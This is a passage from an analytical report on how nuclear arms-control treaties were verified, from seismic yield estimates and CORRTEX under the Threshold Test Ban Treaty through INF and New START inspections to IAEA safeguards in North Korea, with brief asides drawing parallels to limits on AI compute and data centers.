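If two methods each estimate yield with an uncertainty of a factor of 2, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6. Combining three such methods reduces it to 1.5. Combining methods does not correct systematic error, which requires calibration with explosions of known yield at the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment expected combined methods and calibration together to reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3.

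In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended the charge of "likely" Soviet violations by saying that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Uncertainty in the measurements was not evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten meters from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it from the bottom up. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

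The administration claimed that CORRTEX could measure a test's yield to within a factor of 1.3. Such accuracy required careful preparation, because for a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one meter in the distance to the cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX works only if the host announces the test and admits foreign technicians, so it cannot detect secret tests.

On May 30, 1988, the two governments agreed to try the method at both test sites, with American and Soviet teams and their equipment present at each explosion, according to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. They carried out this trial, called the Joint Verification Experiment, that August and September.

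At the Nevada explosion, CORRTEX measured a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, but the State Department declared that the test complied. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument the Americans had called unreliable, measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The comparison shows that on-site measurements can also falsely indicate a violation when the yield is near a limit. It does not show that seismology was the better method, because the two results differ by less than the uncertainty that the administration claimed for CORRTEX.

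The yield measured on site for the Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk is not public. Van der Vink and Paine report that Washington refused to release it even though Moscow had given permission. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated the yield at 118 kilotons from Lg waves recorded at four seismic stations within 750 kilometers. Lg waves travel through the Earth's crust and avoid most of the deep hot rock.

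In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, which allowed another comparison. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent tests, and the relation between wave and yield held to within a factor of 1.3 in every case. Four explosions are a small sample, but they support the view that remote measurement could match CORRTEX once the Soviets had supplied real yields.

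### The 1990 protocol

In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. By then the United States had received Soviet data on five past tests and measured a sixth at the test site. Relations with Moscow had also improved, so it is hard to say how much the measurements contributed to the change.

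The two governments completed a new protocol that year, which added on-site measurement to the treaty. The Senate approved it unanimously on September 25, and the treaty entered into force on December 11, more than 16 years after Nixon signed it. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on October 24, so the United States never measured a Soviet test under the rules it had demanded for most of a decade.

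Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to continue testing promoted CORRTEX partly because the years spent negotiating over it would delay a complete ban, for which it was useless. They quote a former Pentagon official who said some of his colleagues thought this way. Neither writer was neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had funded American seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But Livermore's findings support their technical case, which does not depend on the officials' motives.

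### The comprehensive ban and its sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. The organization preparing to carry out the treaty reports that 187 states have signed it and 178 have ratified it (CTBTO, 2026). The treaty will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including China and the United States.

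The organization already runs the treaty's International Monitoring System and has certified 307 of its 337 planned facilities. These detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The organization shares the data with the states that have signed the treaty, including those with no monitoring network of their own. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force.

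Seismologists tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing different kinds of wave. An earthquake breaks rock over a large area and sends out strong, slow surface waves, while an explosion starts at a point. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares the American explosion in the Joint Verification Experiment with an earthquake close to the Nevada site. The two had almost the same magnitude on one common scale, 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface wave was about ten times larger. The method is less reliable for weaker events, which fewer stations record.

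The network detected all six tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. These were fairly easy cases, because the explosions were large and North Korea announced them. The last two, in September 2016 and September 2017, had magnitudes of 5.0 and 5.6, according to *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion*. Radioactive gas can help prove that an explosion was nuclear, but it is little help in estimating the yield. In one case discussed in *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*, the gas measurements were so uncertain that they were consistent with any yield from 1 to 10 kilotons.

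### The charge against China

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), he said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. By February 17, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge.

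*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, presents two statements by Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organization. On February 6, Floyd said that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the alleged date, and that later analysis had not changed this. On February 17, he added that it had recorded "two very small seismic events," 12 seconds apart, in western China. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons and above, and these events were far below that level. Floyd said that the data alone were not enough to determine the cause with confidence.

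The same day, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw put the magnitude of the alleged test at about 2.75 (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He said the signal fitted neither mining nor an earthquake and came from "a singular explosion" (Arise News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). A single station of the international network, in Kazakhstan, recorded the signals.

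China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, had replied on February 11, citing Floyd's first statement as proof that the charge was "completely groundless" and accusing the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026)). DiNanno had given the Chinese some reason to suspect this, since he mentioned President Trump's announcement on nuclear testing just before raising the alleged Chinese test.

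Neither government's conclusion follows from the seismic data. The network cannot identify explosions below 500 tons, so its data don't rule out a smaller Chinese test. But a signal of magnitude 2.75 could have several causes. In 1987 American and Soviet scientists twice set off 9 tons of conventional explosive in central Kazakhstan, and Khalturin and colleagues give the magnitudes as 3.05 and 3.1. A few tons packed into hard rock could therefore produce a signal as strong as the one Yeaw described. So could a much larger mining blast, because miners usually fire many charges in sequence, which weakens the waves. Khalturin and colleagues also place a fully decoupled nuclear explosion of about 5 kilotons between magnitude 3 and 3.5, so a decoupled test at 2.75 might have had a yield of hundreds of tons or more. These comparisons are rough, since the rock and the magnitude scales may differ.

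The United States may have other, unpublished intelligence. Without it, outsiders cannot confirm the charge, and China can disprove it only by opening the site. VCDNP (2026), a briefing from a Vienna research center for that spring's review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suggested that the nuclear powers consult about activity at their former test sites. The consultations would be voluntary, and the Chinese government would decide how much to show.

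### False charges and unsettled ones

At 150 kilotons, foreign stations detect every explosion, and the main danger is a false charge. A government can reduce that danger by complaining only about estimates far above the limit, but then it misses more real violations. Suppose the uncertainty is a factor of 2 and analysts have removed the systematic error. If a country tests exactly at the limit, a government that complains about every estimate above 150 kilotons will wrongly accuse it about half the time. A government that waits for an estimate above 300 will make that mistake only once in 40 tests, but it will ignore half of all 300-kiloton tests. The same choice arises for any limit on a quantity that outsiders have to infer, including a training compute threshold for AI.

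When the American reviewers of 1977 halved the correction, they chose to risk false charges rather than missed violations, which is a defensible policy for an intelligence agency. Officials later made the mistake of treating these deliberately biased estimates as evidence against the Soviets.

More data can reduce this problem. A few known yields from Semipalatinsk would have exposed the error in 1976, and supplying them would have revealed much less about the Soviet program than opening a weapons plant. The allowance for one or two slight breaches a year also helped, because neither side had to defend an accidental 155-kiloton test as if it were a deliberate violation.

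A ban on all nuclear explosions is hardest to verify for the smallest ones, because their signals are weak and have many possible causes. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that there will always be some size below which seismic monitoring cannot give high confidence, but added that a complete ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits mattered more than undetected tests of that size. Better sensors lower that threshold. An on-site inspection might settle a case that seismic monitoring cannot, if inspectors arrive while there is still evidence to find.

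### The five questions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the yield of underground tests. Foreign seismometers could detect any test near the limit but could only roughly measure its yield. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, including those too small for the international network to identify.

No violation of either treaty has been established. The Soviet Union may have slightly exceeded 150 kilotons a few times, but the evidence is at least as consistent with compliance. The charge against China is unconfirmed and concerns a treaty that is not yet in force.

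There is no true detection lag without an established violation. The United States first complained about Soviet yields soon after the limit took effect in 1976. It publicly accused China more than five and a half years after the alleged test.

The dispute with the Soviet Union ended when Washington softened its accusation and ratified the treaty, without any documented change in Soviet behavior. The dispute with China was unresolved when the Vienna briefing appeared in April 2026.

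Both countries observed the threshold treaty for more than 14 years before it entered into force, despite nearly a decade of accusations. The comprehensive treaty has lacked the ratifications it needs since 1996, and its inspectors cannot visit the site in China until the remaining countries ratify it.

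## The INF Treaty and New START: before and after inspections stopped

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first US-Soviet treaty with intrusive inspections. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. INF inspectors finished their work in May 2001, but the treaty stayed in force until August 2019. New START inspections stopped in March 2020, and that treaty lasted until February 2026. Satellite monitoring continued in both cases, so each treaty allows a comparison between periods with and without on-site inspections under the same limits.

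### The ban on intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty banned land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. It allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and this exception later caused much of the trouble with the treaty.

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). The Soviet missiles included 654 SS-20s, which were mobile and carried three warheads each. From then on, neither country could legally have any of the banned missiles. A single one would prove a violation, so analysts did not need the exact counts that SALT I had required.

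The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection:

- Baseline inspections in 1988 checked each side's declaration of what it had and where.
- Elimination inspections confirmed the destruction of the missiles and launchers.
- Closeout inspections confirmed that a site had stopped all banned activity.
- Short-notice inspections, under an annual quota, checked that declared sites stayed that way.
- Continuous monitoring kept inspectors permanently outside one missile plant in each country.

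The Soviets had declared 133 sites and the Americans 31. On July 1, 1988, the first American team went to an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, and 50 Soviet inspectors landed in California the same day, according to International Information Programs, a State Department publisher. American teams made 115 inspections in the first 90 days. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. By June 1994 each side had made 105, by the Federation of American Scientists' count, which was the full quota to that point.

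In all, the United States made 540 inspections and the other parties made 311, according to figures Ambassador Steven Steiner gave in Moscow (International Information Programs, *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). These totals appear to leave out the continuous monitoring, which the Federation of American Scientists counted separately.

### The monitors at the factory gate

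The permanent monitors worked at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and at Magna, Utah. They were nearly left out of the treaty. According to The American Conservative, the Soviets at first wanted to keep some SS-20s, and the United States insisted on stationing inspectors outside the Votkinsk factory to monitor production. The Soviets refused, but later agreed to give up the SS-20 entirely, which seemed to make the monitors unnecessary. In November 1987, a few weeks before the signing, a Soviet declaration about an intercontinental missile reopened the question of whether monitors were needed.

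The treaty permitted the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the SS-25 had the same first stage as the SS-20. A satellite could photograph a closed missile canister but could not show which of the two missiles was inside.

Inspectors had two ways to tell which missile was in a canister. At the factories they used weight sensors and X-ray scanners, which Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, describe as more intrusive than anything they would propose today. They also carried neutron detectors. Plutonium gives off neutrons, and the three warheads of an SS-20 produced a different reading from the single warhead of an SS-25, so an inspector could identify the missile without opening the canister.

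Gate monitoring suits missiles, which are large and easy to count. Glaser and Niemeyer note that the IAEA has been reluctant to adopt it, partly because the agency deals mostly with nuclear material, often in bulk.

All of this ended on schedule, 13 years after the treaty took effect and ten years after the last eliminations. At the same time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the parties stopped opening the roofs of shelters for mobile missiles, a cooperative measure that had let satellites see inside. The ban had no end date, and the parties still had to report changes to some of their declared data.

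### The 9M729 cruise missile

In 2013 American diplomats told Russia that they suspected a violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. The missile was the 9M729.

The charge depended on combining two sets of tests, each of which could have been legal by itself. According to the American assessment, Russia first fired the missile more than 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher on land. The treaty allowed this if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia also fired the 9M729 from a mobile launcher, but never beyond 500 kilometers. If the two sets of tests used the same missile, Russia had built a mobile land-based missile with a prohibited range.

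Russia answered that the missile it had fired from the fixed launcher was not the 9M729. According to Podvig and Woolf, all indications are that the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. It showed this evidence to some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion, but never gave it to Russia or the public, presumably to protect its sources.

The United States was slow to give details of its accusation. The two governments did not discuss the missile in the treaty's own forum, the Special Verification Commission, until late 2016. The United States publicly named the missile only in late 2017 and explained the alleged violation a year later. Podvig and Woolf consider it virtually certain that Russia knew all along which missile the United States meant. But the secrecy made it easy for Moscow to say that it had seen no evidence, and the two governments never agreed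 on the basic facts, although they had done so in the Krasnoyarsk case.

Russia made three countercharges, some of which dated from 2000 or 2001:

- The United States used intermediate-range missiles as targets in tests of its missile defenses.
- Its armed drones were, in effect, ground-launched cruise missiles.
- It had installed MK-41 launchers on land for missile defense interceptors. The navy used the same type of launcher at sea to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

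The United States denied that any of these activities broke the treaty. Like the American charge, the complaint about the MK-41 concerned naval technology that might have a prohibited use on land. Because the treaty exempted ships, such suspicions were hard to settle from outside.

The Obama administration said it wanted Russia to return to compliance with the INF Treaty, but apparently expected it to admit the violation first. Russian leaders would not, and they had expressed doubts about the treaty before. The Trump administration was more skeptical of arms control. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach, and in February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019.

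The evidence against Russia has grown since then. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at his country, and another Ukrainian official said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine is not neutral, and by then the treaty no longer prohibited the missile. But if the figure is right, the missile can fly more than twice the minimum range the treaty banned. *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty* (Schneider 2026) treats the case as proved and as part of a pattern going back to the Soviet era. Russia has never admitted the violation, so under the strict definition used for the other treaties it remains an allegation, though a strong one.

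### Could inspectors have found the missile?

The terms of the INF Treaty weaken the argument that Russia cheated because the inspectors had left, although it cheated after they left. The short-notice inspections covered only sites designated in the treaty, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, points out. The permanent monitors watched a plant that assembled ballistic missiles. Neither arrangement gave the United States the right to visit new factories or test sites that Russia had not declared.

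Even access to the missile might not have been enough to determine its range. An inspector can measure a cruise missile's length and diameter, but its range also depends on its engine and fuel, and the treaty's definition of range was vague. The best evidence of range is a long test flight, which a government can track with remote sensors. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the inspections suited the missiles of the 1980s but were not meant to establish the characteristics of new ones.

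It could have helped if Russia had let American specialists examine the missiles from the fixed and mobile launchers side by side to check whether they were the same. In return, Russian specialists could have examined the MK-41 launchers. The treaty had not provided for either visit, even when its inspections were in full operation.

The end of inspections did cause harm indirectly, by removing a regular reason for the two sides' technical experts to meet. The Special Verification Commission met 23 times during the 13 years of inspections. When the 9M729 dispute began, the two sides argued for about three years, mostly outside the commission. Continued inspections might have given the experts a chance to discuss the missile before presidents became involved.

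The INF record is therefore weaker evidence for inspections than the dates suggest. The suspected violation came after the inspectors left, but the inspections probably would not have prevented or exposed it. Relations between the two countries also worsened over the same years, which could explain both the missile and the failure to settle the dispute.

### START's red box

A government may overlook a likely violation even when it has inspectors. START was in force from 1994 to 2009 and provided for on-site inspections throughout, yet the United States did not object when Russia put several warheads on its Topol-M missile and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

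Russia had a practical reason to want more than one warhead on each new missile. The Topol-M was the only intercontinental missile it was producing, and its older missiles, which carried several warheads each, were wearing out. If it had kept to one warhead per new missile, its total would have fallen sharply.

START required a new type of missile to differ visibly from existing types in ways related to how it worked. The RS-24 did not, so in December 2007 the treaty's consultative body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, accepted the painted launcher and the red box as a substitute. The box let inspectors tell the two missiles apart, but it had no bearing on whether Russia was entitled to the RS-24.

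The RS-24's additional warheads had more obvious military importance than the 9M729. But the United States, which had no inspectors in the INF dispute, pressed its charge about the 9M729 until the treaty collapsed. Inspectors can reduce doubt about what another country has built, but political leaders still decide whether to object.

The choice not to object to the RS-24 avoided a public dispute over a treaty that both governments wanted to keep, and it let inspectors continue to count the missiles. But it also means the absence of a formal charge does not prove compliance. Schneider notes that American reports recorded other Russian violations of START, so the inspections did not end complaints.

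### What New START limited

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave both countries seven years to meet three limits:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not
- 1,550 warheads on the deployed missiles and bombers

A missile counted as deployed when it was in its launcher. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry more, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime. START had allowed 6,000 warheads under its own counting rules (Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*).

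Satellites could do much of the monitoring of launchers and bombers. Warheads were harder to monitor because they sit under a cover at the tip of a missile, and the missile is inside a silo, a submarine or a canister. Both countries had removed warheads from some of their missiles and kept them in storage. They could put hundreds back without building new launchers.

The parties exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when a missile moved or left its launcher. Every missile and bomber had its own identification tag. The treaty also allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten, called Type One, were at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, called Type Two, were at sites without deployed weapons, such as storage depots, repair facilities and former bases.

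### How inspectors counted warheads

A Type One inspection of a missile base went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors named the base at short notice, and the host had an hour before it had to stop movements there.
2. The host declared how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile at the base carried. These are the cones that bring warheads back through the atmosphere, and the treaty counted each one as a warhead.
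3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The host removed its nose cover, either at the launcher or after moving the front section to another building while the inspectors kept it in view. A second cover hid the design of the reentry vehicles.
5. The inspectors counted the bumps under this cover and compared the number with the declaration. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, they could check it with a radiation detector.

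The host had to make its declaration before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a share *p* of its missiles, and the inspectors chose *n* missiles at random. Their chance of finding at least one false declaration would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With ten checks a year, the chance of catching a violation is about 40 percent if the country has cheated on one missile in 20, and about 65 percent if it has cheated on one in ten. Over two years, the chance at one in 20 rises to about 64 percent. If the country has cheated on only one missile in 100, the chance in a single year is about 10 percent. These figures are rough, because inspectors first had to choose a base and sometimes used a visit to check a bomber. But they show that the inspections had a good chance of exposing widespread cheating within a few years and little chance of finding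 a handful of extra warheads.

Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon at the negotiations, told the Senate that the risk of being caught would help deter cheating (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*). Critics thought the inspections were too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* criticizes the treaty for dropping START's cooperative measures and its continuous monitoring of mobile missile production, and for reducing the data exchanges. The inspections did have gaps. American inspectors found that an hour's warning was often enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers off the base. The Russians objected to the hard covers on the American Trident missile, which they feared could hide additional warheads.

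### The loss of inspectors and then of data

The United States and Russia agreed to suspend New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but data exchanges and notifications continued. In 2022 the United States wanted to resume inspections, but Russia refused to admit the inspectors and stopped holding sessions of the treaty's consultative commission.

In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would suspend New START. He accused the West of trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while still seeking access to its nuclear facilities. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he would resume the treaty only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on February 28 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits.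 The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in return.

From then on, each country had to rely on its own intelligence. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, the United States could no longer give Congress a total for Russia's deployed weapons. It concluded with high confidence that Russia had not carried out "any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits," but it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. Russia had been close to that limit in its last data update, and the department thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

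The department said that analysts had no baseline without the data exchanges. Without notifications, they could miss smaller changes, such as a submarine unloading its missiles before a long period of maintenance, and without inspections they could not check the declared number of warheads on a chosen missile. The department acknowledged that none of these measures would have removed all uncertainty, but said they provided information that satellites and other national technical means could not supply on their own.

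American officials did not consider the uncertainty dangerous. The same report concluded that the Russian violations did not threaten American national security. A few extra warheads would have made little military difference when each country had more than 1,500.

Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations of the main limits, particularly those on missiles and bombers. The evidence only partly supports this conclusion. Nobody knows of a large Russian violation during these years, so the finding of no large-scale activity did not test whether American satellites could detect one. Analysts could also still draw on nine years of inspections and twelve years of data, which would have become less useful as Russia replaced its missiles. But the report shows that the American government was prepared to rule out a large buildup without inspectors,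 and to tell Congress so.

Later reports could not show how long this confidence would have lasted, because New START expired on February 5, 2026.

### After the treaty

New START's expiry also ended the formal ban on interfering with satellites and other national technical means, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* warned it would. The State Department's annual compliance reports stopped too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged Congress to require new ones, because the public versions gave Americans a rare view of Russian nuclear forces.

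Neither country has agreed to new limits. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, CBS News reported. When asked on February 17 whether the two sides were quietly observing those limits, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL. Both countries may still be within the limits, but neither has to supply the data that would confirm it.

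The Trump administration wants China to join any new treaty. China, which has a smaller arsenal, has traditionally seen arms control as a way for the two largest nuclear powers to restrain its growth. In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman called the absence of a treaty "extremely dangerous" and asked for urgent talks, but said they could not ignore British and French weapons (VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*). China was still resisting a three-way treaty in mid-November, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

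Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. Blinova (2026) wrote in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that they had agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Agreeing on that need is much less than agreeing on limits or on how to check them.

### Proposals to verify a treaty without inspectors

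Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, published their proposal three months before New START expired. They expected Russia to keep refusing inspections, so they asked how much satellites could verify if both countries cooperated. They call this approach "cooperative technical means."

The two countries would first reaffirm New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would then display their weapons on request. One country would choose one of the other's silos or submarines and name a period of time, and the other would open the silo door or the submarine's hatches while a satellite passed overhead. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes that satellites could read.

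The host would remove a missile's nose cover and leave the reentry vehicles exposed while the satellite passed overhead, so that the other party could count the warheads. Alternatively, the parties could assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and count only the missiles.

Some of this is clearly possible. In 2021, private analysts used commercial satellite images to find hundreds of new missile silos in northern China within two months. Loading a missile into a silo also takes time and heavy equipment. A Sandia National Laboratories study estimated that this takes about 12 hours for Russia's large SS-18. Satellites that passed over more often than every 12 hours would have a good chance of seeing the work, and radar satellites could see it at night and through cloud.

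Warheads in storage would be harder to monitor. New START did not cover them or shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 and the United States about 200. Morić and Korda suggest watching the roads around storage sites with radar. A radar satellite records the phase of the returning signal, which depends on the distance to the ground. If nothing has disturbed the ground between two passes, the phase pattern stays nearly the same, but tire tracks change it. The host country could cover the roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them to make any movement easier to see. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would slow any attempt to remove weapons.

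### The objections

Satellite images may not show whether an open silo is loaded. In one commercial image of a submarine, five bumps in the open tubes could have been missiles or protective seals. American military satellites are about three times sharper than most commercial ones, judging by a classified photograph that Trump published in 2019. But a country could put an inflatable decoy in an empty silo or cover a loaded one. Morić and Korda suggest painting the missiles in bright colors, lighting the silos and placing radar reflectors in the empty ones.

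Satellites also could not tell a nuclear warhead from a dummy, but this matters less than it seems because New START counted reentry vehicles whatever they contained. If a satellite could count a missile's reentry vehicles correctly, that count would be an upper limit on the number of warheads the missile carried.

Timing is a more serious weakness. A satellite can observe a missile only briefly, and its orbit is predictable. Under New START, inspectors stayed with the front section of the missile from the time the host removed it until they had counted the reentry vehicles. Under the new proposal, the host might have time to remove some reentry vehicles before the satellite arrived. Morić and Korda would reduce this risk by revealing the choice of missile as late as possible. They concede that small-scale deception would remain possible but argue that larger-scale deception would be harder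 to hide.

They also argue that inspections seldom uncover violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate is a better warning sign. This is true but incomplete, because inspections that find nothing may have deterred cheating. American military and intelligence leaders valued the access. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said during the ratification debate that "from an intelligence perspective only" the United States was better off with New START.

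Morić and Korda believe that satellites could eventually provide as much transparency as New START did, but only if every party cooperates, including by opening its silo doors. Their proposal would restore far more information than satellites alone can collect. Russia might accept it more easily than inspections, since Putin objected specifically to Americans trying to reach Russian nuclear facilities. But Russia has also withheld the data exchanges since 2023, although these gave nobody access to its bases.

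### The five questions

The table answers the five questions for each treaty, with and without inspections.

| | INF with inspections, 1988–2001 | INF without inspections, 2001–2019 | New START with inspections, 2011–2020 | New START without inspections, 2020–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did it limit, and was it visible? | All land-based missiles of 500–5,500 km. Bases were visible, but telling an SS-20 from an SS-25 could require inspectors | The same missiles. The range of a new cruise missile was visible mainly in flight tests | Launchers and bombers, which were visible, and warheads, which only inspectors could count | The same weapons. Nobody outside could count the warheads |
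| Which violations are established? | None of the ban on production and testing | None by the strict definition, but strong evidence on the 9M729 | None of the three limits | None of the three limits. Russia openly refused inspections and data |
| How long was the detection lag? | Does not apply | About five years | Does not apply | None for the refusals. Unknown for any small excess of warheads |
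| Did the dispute end in compliance? | Does not apply | No | Does not apply | No |
| What became of the treaty? | It continued after the inspections ended | The United States withdrew | The parties continued it, and extended it in 2021 | It expired on its final date |

The lag between the first 9M729 tests and the first American complaint is uncertain because neither government has published a full record of the tests. American press reports in 2014 dated the first tests to as early as 2008, five years before the complaint. The United States detected the tests without inspectors, but it could not prove its case to Russia without revealing how it knew.

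## Nuclear safeguards in North Korea and Iran: finding undeclared sites

Inspections under the INF Treaty and New START covered sites that the host country had listed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a harder task in North Korea and Iran. Both countries had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons, and both let inspectors into the sites they declared but left others undeclared. The inspectors could measure uranium and plutonium precisely, but usually needed help from governments with satellites or spies to know which other buildings to ask about.

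### Accounting for declared material

A state with a safeguards agreement reports its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the reports much as auditors check a company's accounts. For each plant and period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. If the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is larger than measurement error can explain, someone may have diverted material.

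The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities," each roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. About 250,000 significant quantities are under safeguards worldwide, and inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the past year, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*.

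This method reveals little about undeclared sites. A secret plant that runs on undeclared uranium changes no term in the equation, so the accounts of the declared plants still balance. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centers would have the same gap. The NPT requires safeguards on all material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, declared or not, but inspectors on routine visits could enter only the declared plants. To look elsewhere, the agency had to demand a "special inspection," which is like a challenge inspection except that the agency requests it. For about two decades, the agency never used this power to look for undeclared material.

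During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited declared facilities at Iraq's Tuwaitha research center while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there and at unreported sites. The agency learned the extent of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. IAEA member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a safeguards agreement. A state that accepts the protocol reports more of its nuclear industry, including the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also grants inspectors "complementary access" to places outside its declared plants, where they can wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

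### North Korea's declaration

The IAEA began work in North Korea before the Additional Protocol existed. North Korea had joined the NPT in December 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It reported its nuclear material on May 4, 1992, and inspections began that month. At the Nyongbyon research center, inspectors saw a nearly finished plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing. The North Koreans said they had run the plant once, in 1990, and presented the resulting plutonium and liquid waste.

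Chemists can use such samples to learn how and when plutonium was produced. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. Reprocessing removes americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. Samples of plutonium and waste from the same reprocessing run should give matching results.

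Inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration began to appear in July 1992, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel. The plutonium and the waste also did not match each other, and they were not consistent with a single reprocessing run. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that the mismatch suggested North Korea had plutonium it had not declared.

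The agency took more samples and asked for operating records. In September its officials briefly visited two places at Nyongbyon they suspected of holding nuclear waste. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other they saw what looked like a one-story building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level, which nobody had shown them.

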